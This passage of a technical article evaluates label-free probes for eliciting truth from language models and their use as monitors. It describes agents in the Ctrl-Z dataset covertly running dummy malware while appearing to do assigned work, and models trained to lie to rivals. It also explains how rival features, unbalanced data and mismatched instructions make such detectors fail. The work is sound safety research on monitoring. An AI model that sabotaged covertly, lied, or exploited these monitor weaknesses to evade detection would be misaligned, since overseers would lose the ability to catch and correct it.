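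The experiment with Alice's opinion shows most clearly that runs can agree on the wrong thing. With the random words, the CCS seeds split, which gave a user some reason for suspicion. Once the prompt included Alice's view, the seeds no longer split, PCA and k-means gave the same answers, and all of them reported what Alice thought. A designer without labels could not have learned from the agreement matrix that the three methods and 50 seeds agreed only on her opinion. Constant labelings also make every run match every other on 100% of the items, so the share of "Yes" answers belongs beside the matrix.

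## Testing the remedies on unbalanced, distracting and unanswerable data

A designer needs data with known answers to expose a mistake that every seed shares. Standard benchmarks are a poor choice because they satisfy the assumptions behind the remedies. The datasets that Burns and colleagues used were balanced, and most of their questions had definite answers. An ordinary movie review also has few other prominent features that a probe could find instead of sentiment.

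Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack these advantages. None of the methods they tried did well on all of them.

### The test sets and the methods

The tests assume that a user has unlabeled examples of a hard task, labeled examples of a much easier one, and a pretrained language model with no further training. During training, a method can't use the class proportions, the distracting features or a list of the unanswerable questions. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

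| Dataset | Task | Difficulty | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with a cue | Say which of two solutions is right | A cue on one solution, chosen at random | 8B |
| LIAR | Judge whether a political statement is factually correct | Political leaning, unrelated to correctness | 8B |
| Civil Comments | Judge whether a comment is, say, sexually explicit | Another property, such as toxicity | 8B |
| GSM8K, unbalanced | Judge one solution | 0% to 100% right solutions in training | 8B |
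| Ctrl-Z | Rank safe computer commands above malicious ones | 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences in training | Both |
| GSM8K with political opinions | Judge solutions and opinions together | Opinions have no right answer | 70B |

For the cue in the first row, either the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as one solution, one solution had extra punctuation, or one solution was in the past or future tense. The professor cue tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with people.

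The prompting methods score a claim by asking the model whether it is true and taking the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The prompt contains either no examples, examples with random labels, or examples that the model labeled itself by the bootstrapping described earlier. Bootstrapping is a substitute for ICM, which takes much more compute.

The probes were CCS, PCA, and a baseline with random weights. *Easy-to-hard training* fits a probe to labeled statements that one number is larger than another, then applies it to the hard task. Prompts with correct labels and probes trained on correct labels served as ceilings.

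### Reading an AUROC

Most of the results are in AUROC, the chance that a true item outscores a false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

AUROC suits unbalanced data because it doesn't depend on the proportion of examples in each class. A program that labels every command sequence safe is 99% accurate when 99% are safe, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its scores are tied.

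An AUROC of 0.75 is weaker than it sounds for finding rare items. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC that flags 10% of the safe sequences will flag about 37% of the malicious ones. At the same false alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 flags about 62% of them, and one with an AUROC of 0.67 flags about 25%. Among 1,000 sequences with ten malicious ones, even the detector with an AUROC of 0.87 raises 99 false alarms and finds about six malicious sequences.

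### Rival features

The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. With extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on the unmodified problems, and with changed tense, within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represents the professor's agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

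LIAR and Civil Comments are more worrying because nobody added their rival features. When the LIAR prompt asked about political leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than factual correctness, as they should. When it asked about factual correctness, the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better. On Civil Comments, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well or better. Each of these two remedies worked on only one of the datasets, and a user without labels couldn't have known which to trust.

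### Unbalanced training data

As the arithmetic for CCS showed, subtracting the mean of each half of the contrast pairs should remove the truth signal when the training answers are all right or all wrong. As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than on balanced data when every training solution in GSM8K was right. But when every solution was wrong, they did about as well as on balanced data, or better.

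Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. The small model may have mistaken some of the wrong solutions for right ones, so that its own judgements varied even though the correct labels didn't. Mean subtraction removes only what the "Yes" statements have in common, so the probe could still find this variation. If this explanation is right, the good result depends on the model's errors and may not carry over to a stronger model.

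The command sequences in Ctrl-Z come from agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the commands, either doing an assigned task or trying to download and run dummy malware while appearing to do the task. Filtering left 3,438 ten-step sequences, and no task appeared in both the training and test data.

When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard training exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model it reached 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with that model on balanced data.

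Imbalance isn't the only cause of the low scores, since the label-free methods did poorly even with 50% safe sequences. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths on average, so a probe that sorts by length learns almost nothing about safety.

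A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the commands in the malicious ones. A probe trained on correct labels could learn to use the weaker model's style as a shortcut, which would make the ceiling look too high.

### Questions that have no answer

On the mixture of mathematics and politics, a good method would give right solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measure this by

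relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, Var is their variance and μ their mean. The table shows how it behaves if half the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1.

| Scores on political opinions | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 3 | 18% |

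Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every label-free or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the opinion and mathematics scores have the same mean, a relative confidence of 60% implies that the opinion scores are spread about 82% as widely as the mathematics scores.

CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics, a distinction that its loss allows as readily as the one between true and false. Bootstrapping ranked the solutions well but labelled all the politically liberal answers correct. The dataset is partly responsible, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that combining two such different kinds of text is unrealistic.

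A probe with only two classes has no suitable class for such items. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that these probes confidently label statements that are neither true nor false as "true" or "false", and recommends a separate class for them. The supervised ceiling did well on the mixture because the researchers had trained it to output 0.5 for opinions, which requires knowing in advance which items are opinions.

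### Ensembles and labeled easy data

Canavan and colleagues tested two ideas for improving on these results. An ensemble adds up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, in the hope that at least one of them tracks the truth. One way to set the weights is by consensus, adding the probes one at a time and reversing any that disagree with the running sum on at least half of the training items. This makes the probes point the same way, but it is itself a coherence objective. If most of the probes respond more strongly to political leaning than to truth, so will their sum.

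The other way uses the easy labeled data. Each probe gets a weight proportional to e^((A − 0.5)/0.1), where A is its AUROC on the number comparisons. A probe with A = 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of one with A = 0.5, but if the other 255 probes in the ensemble are all at 0.5, the first probe has only 18% of the total weight.

The second idea is to train a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss for the hard data and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy data. The CCS loss should lead the probe to properties that divide the hard data, and the easy labels should exclude those unrelated to truth. The easy labels also determine which side means "true".

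Both ideas sometimes beat the other methods, but not reliably. On the unbalanced command data, easy-to-hard training with the easy labels alone reached 0.87 with the larger model, while no other method, including the combined loss, exceeded 0.75. The CCS term in the combined loss apparently pulled the probe toward a property like length. On LIAR, neither the combined loss nor the easy labels alone overcame political leaning.

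The 0.87 is the best result on unbalanced commands, but it may not carry over to other tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes trained on one task fail on very different ones, and that probes trained separately on several tasks have little in common. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that only some language models have a consistent direction for truth, depending on how capable they are. That could explain the gap between 0.67 and 0.87 on Ctrl-Z. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that training on easy data doesn't work well in practice if the hard data are different enough.

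### Normalizing each cluster separately

An earlier remedy changes the activations before any probe is trained on them. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Walter Laurito and colleagues first explain how the word "banana" can mislead CCS even though it appears in both halves of a contrast pair. A model may also represent combinations, they argue, such as "banana with a positive answer, or shed with a negative one". Only one half of each pair has this feature, and the word determines which. The feature averages zero over the whole dataset, so ordinary mean subtraction does not remove it.

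Their method averages the two activations of each pair, groups the averages into clusters, and normalizes the "Yes" and "No" halves separately within each cluster. Among the banana questions, every "positive" statement has the combined feature, so subtracting their mean removes it. The truth signal should survive because each pair contains one true and one false statement, so the pair's average is the same whichever is true, and the clusters can't depend on the answers.

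The table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B, with the CCS results averaged over 50 probes. The last two rows use claims that include many popular misconceptions.

| Prompt | CCS | CCS, by cluster | PCA | PCA, by cluster | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion stated | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Tricky claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
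| Tricky claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

The method helped most in the case it was designed for. It didn't reduce sensitivity to the prompt, and Laurito and colleagues say it can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Canavan and colleagues later found no appreciable improvement over ordinary normalization when the GSM8K prompts included the professor's opinion. Perhaps the clusters didn't follow the professor's choice, which depends on matching a number to one of two solutions and is less conspicuous than a repeated word.

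Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the experiment in which Alice avoids the word "company", because nearly all their probes gave the right topic, even with ordinary normalization. They think the most likely reason is model size, since Mistral-7B has a tenth as many parameters as the model in the original experiment. A rival feature that is absent from a small model may be prominent in a larger one, so tests on small models can give overly optimistic results.

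### Data on which the explanations disagree

A probe that scores well may be tracking truth or something that usually accompanies it. To tell which, we need examples where the two differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a test without such examples can be badly misleading. In its experiment, a language model learns to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the answer the task requires, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either the truth or the required answer.

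At the final layer of one model, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, so it had followed the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the task was easy because the prompt stated the secret bit. Still, the first probe's near-zero score was not evidence that the model had lost the information.

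von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the same principle to eight existing probes. They had three language models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then put both answers after the character's instructions, so that a probe couldn't tell them apart by the instructions. Three further tests set truth against one rival each:

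- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrong answers as examples, so the model finds another wrong answer more likely.
- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false.
- Compliance: only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets.

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

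| Probe | Instructions differ | Same instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest chat replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
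| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four existing probes score well in the first column. On the compliance test, they rank most wrong answers above right ones, even though their developers trained them on labeled examples. Labels can't rule out another feature that agrees with them throughout the training data.

The new probe's training data included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, so its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are partly a result of its training. It also did best with the invented characters, which is better evidence. But on another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three rival tests and still scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same instructions. Something other than the three known rivals must have caused that low score.

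### A test plan for a task without labels

Suppose a company wants a label-free probe to find sabotage among the commands its AI agents run, but nobody can say which real command sequences are sabotage. It could test the probe as follows.

1. Build a stand-in dataset with known answers. Have agents do ordinary work on some tasks and attempt harmless, planted sabotage on others, and record which is which. Use the same language model for the probe as in the real task. Look for leaks like the weaker model's commands in Ctrl-Z.
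2. Fix every choice without the answers, including the prompt, the layer, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing a run. Orient the probe as in real use, for example with eleven known answers. Benchmarks often skip this step. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output from language models, orients its CCS probe using all its training labels.
3. Start with balanced data and no added cue. Compare the method with a random probe, the model's own answers and a supervised probe. If the supervised probe fails, the activations probably don't contain the answer in a form that a probe can read. If the random probe does as well as the method, the training added nothing.
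4. Vary the class shares in the training data, say 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% safe, and also 100% sabotage, since the two extremes gave different results on GSM8K. Keep the test data balanced. With 100 items of each class, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.04 around one half. With 10 and 990 it is 0.09.
5. Add one rival cue at a time, such as length or a comment that a manager has approved the commands. Put it on half the safe sequences and half the sabotage, and measure AUROC for truth and for the cue. A result of 0.52 for truth and 0.95 for the cue shows what the probe has learned. Then make the cue point the wrong way every time, so that a probe that follows it scores near 0.
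6. Add items that have no answer but look like the rest. A mathematics problem with a necessary price deleted is better than a political opinion, because a probe can't recognize it by its subject. Measure relative confidence.
7. Combine the difficulties. Canavan and colleagues mostly tested them separately, but real logs may be 99% safe, vary in length and include ambiguous cases all at once.
8. Set the pass mark in advance, for example catching 60% of the sabotage with alarms on 10% of safe sequences in every condition. Have someone who didn't design the remedy choose some of the cues, and save a fresh dataset for the final test.

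Such a plan could also test a remedy that Canavan and colleagues suggest, which is to label the training data roughly with the model's own answers and resample until the two classes look balanced. They caution that rival features and unanswerable questions could spoil the rough labels too.

### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues say their warning about silent failures also applies to their own datasets. Real tasks may contain difficulties that no one has thought to test for, as the result on Gemma 4 suggests. The tests in the paper also leave out a language model that deliberately interferes with the method. A failed stress test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, because it shows that a particular difficulty defeats the method, while a pass covers only the difficulties tested.

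A user can keep testing the method after it is in use by planting known cases among the real ones. If the probe catches all 30 planted sabotage attempts, a miss rate above about 10% is unlikely for attempts of that kind. Real sabotage may look different, and planted cases are least informative about the kinds that people don't know how to imitate. The user can also check how the labels correlate with length, source and format, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A strong correlation doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, but it helps the user choose which sequences to examine by hand first. If the probe usually labels only long sequences as sabotage, for example, the user can start with the short ones it gives that label.
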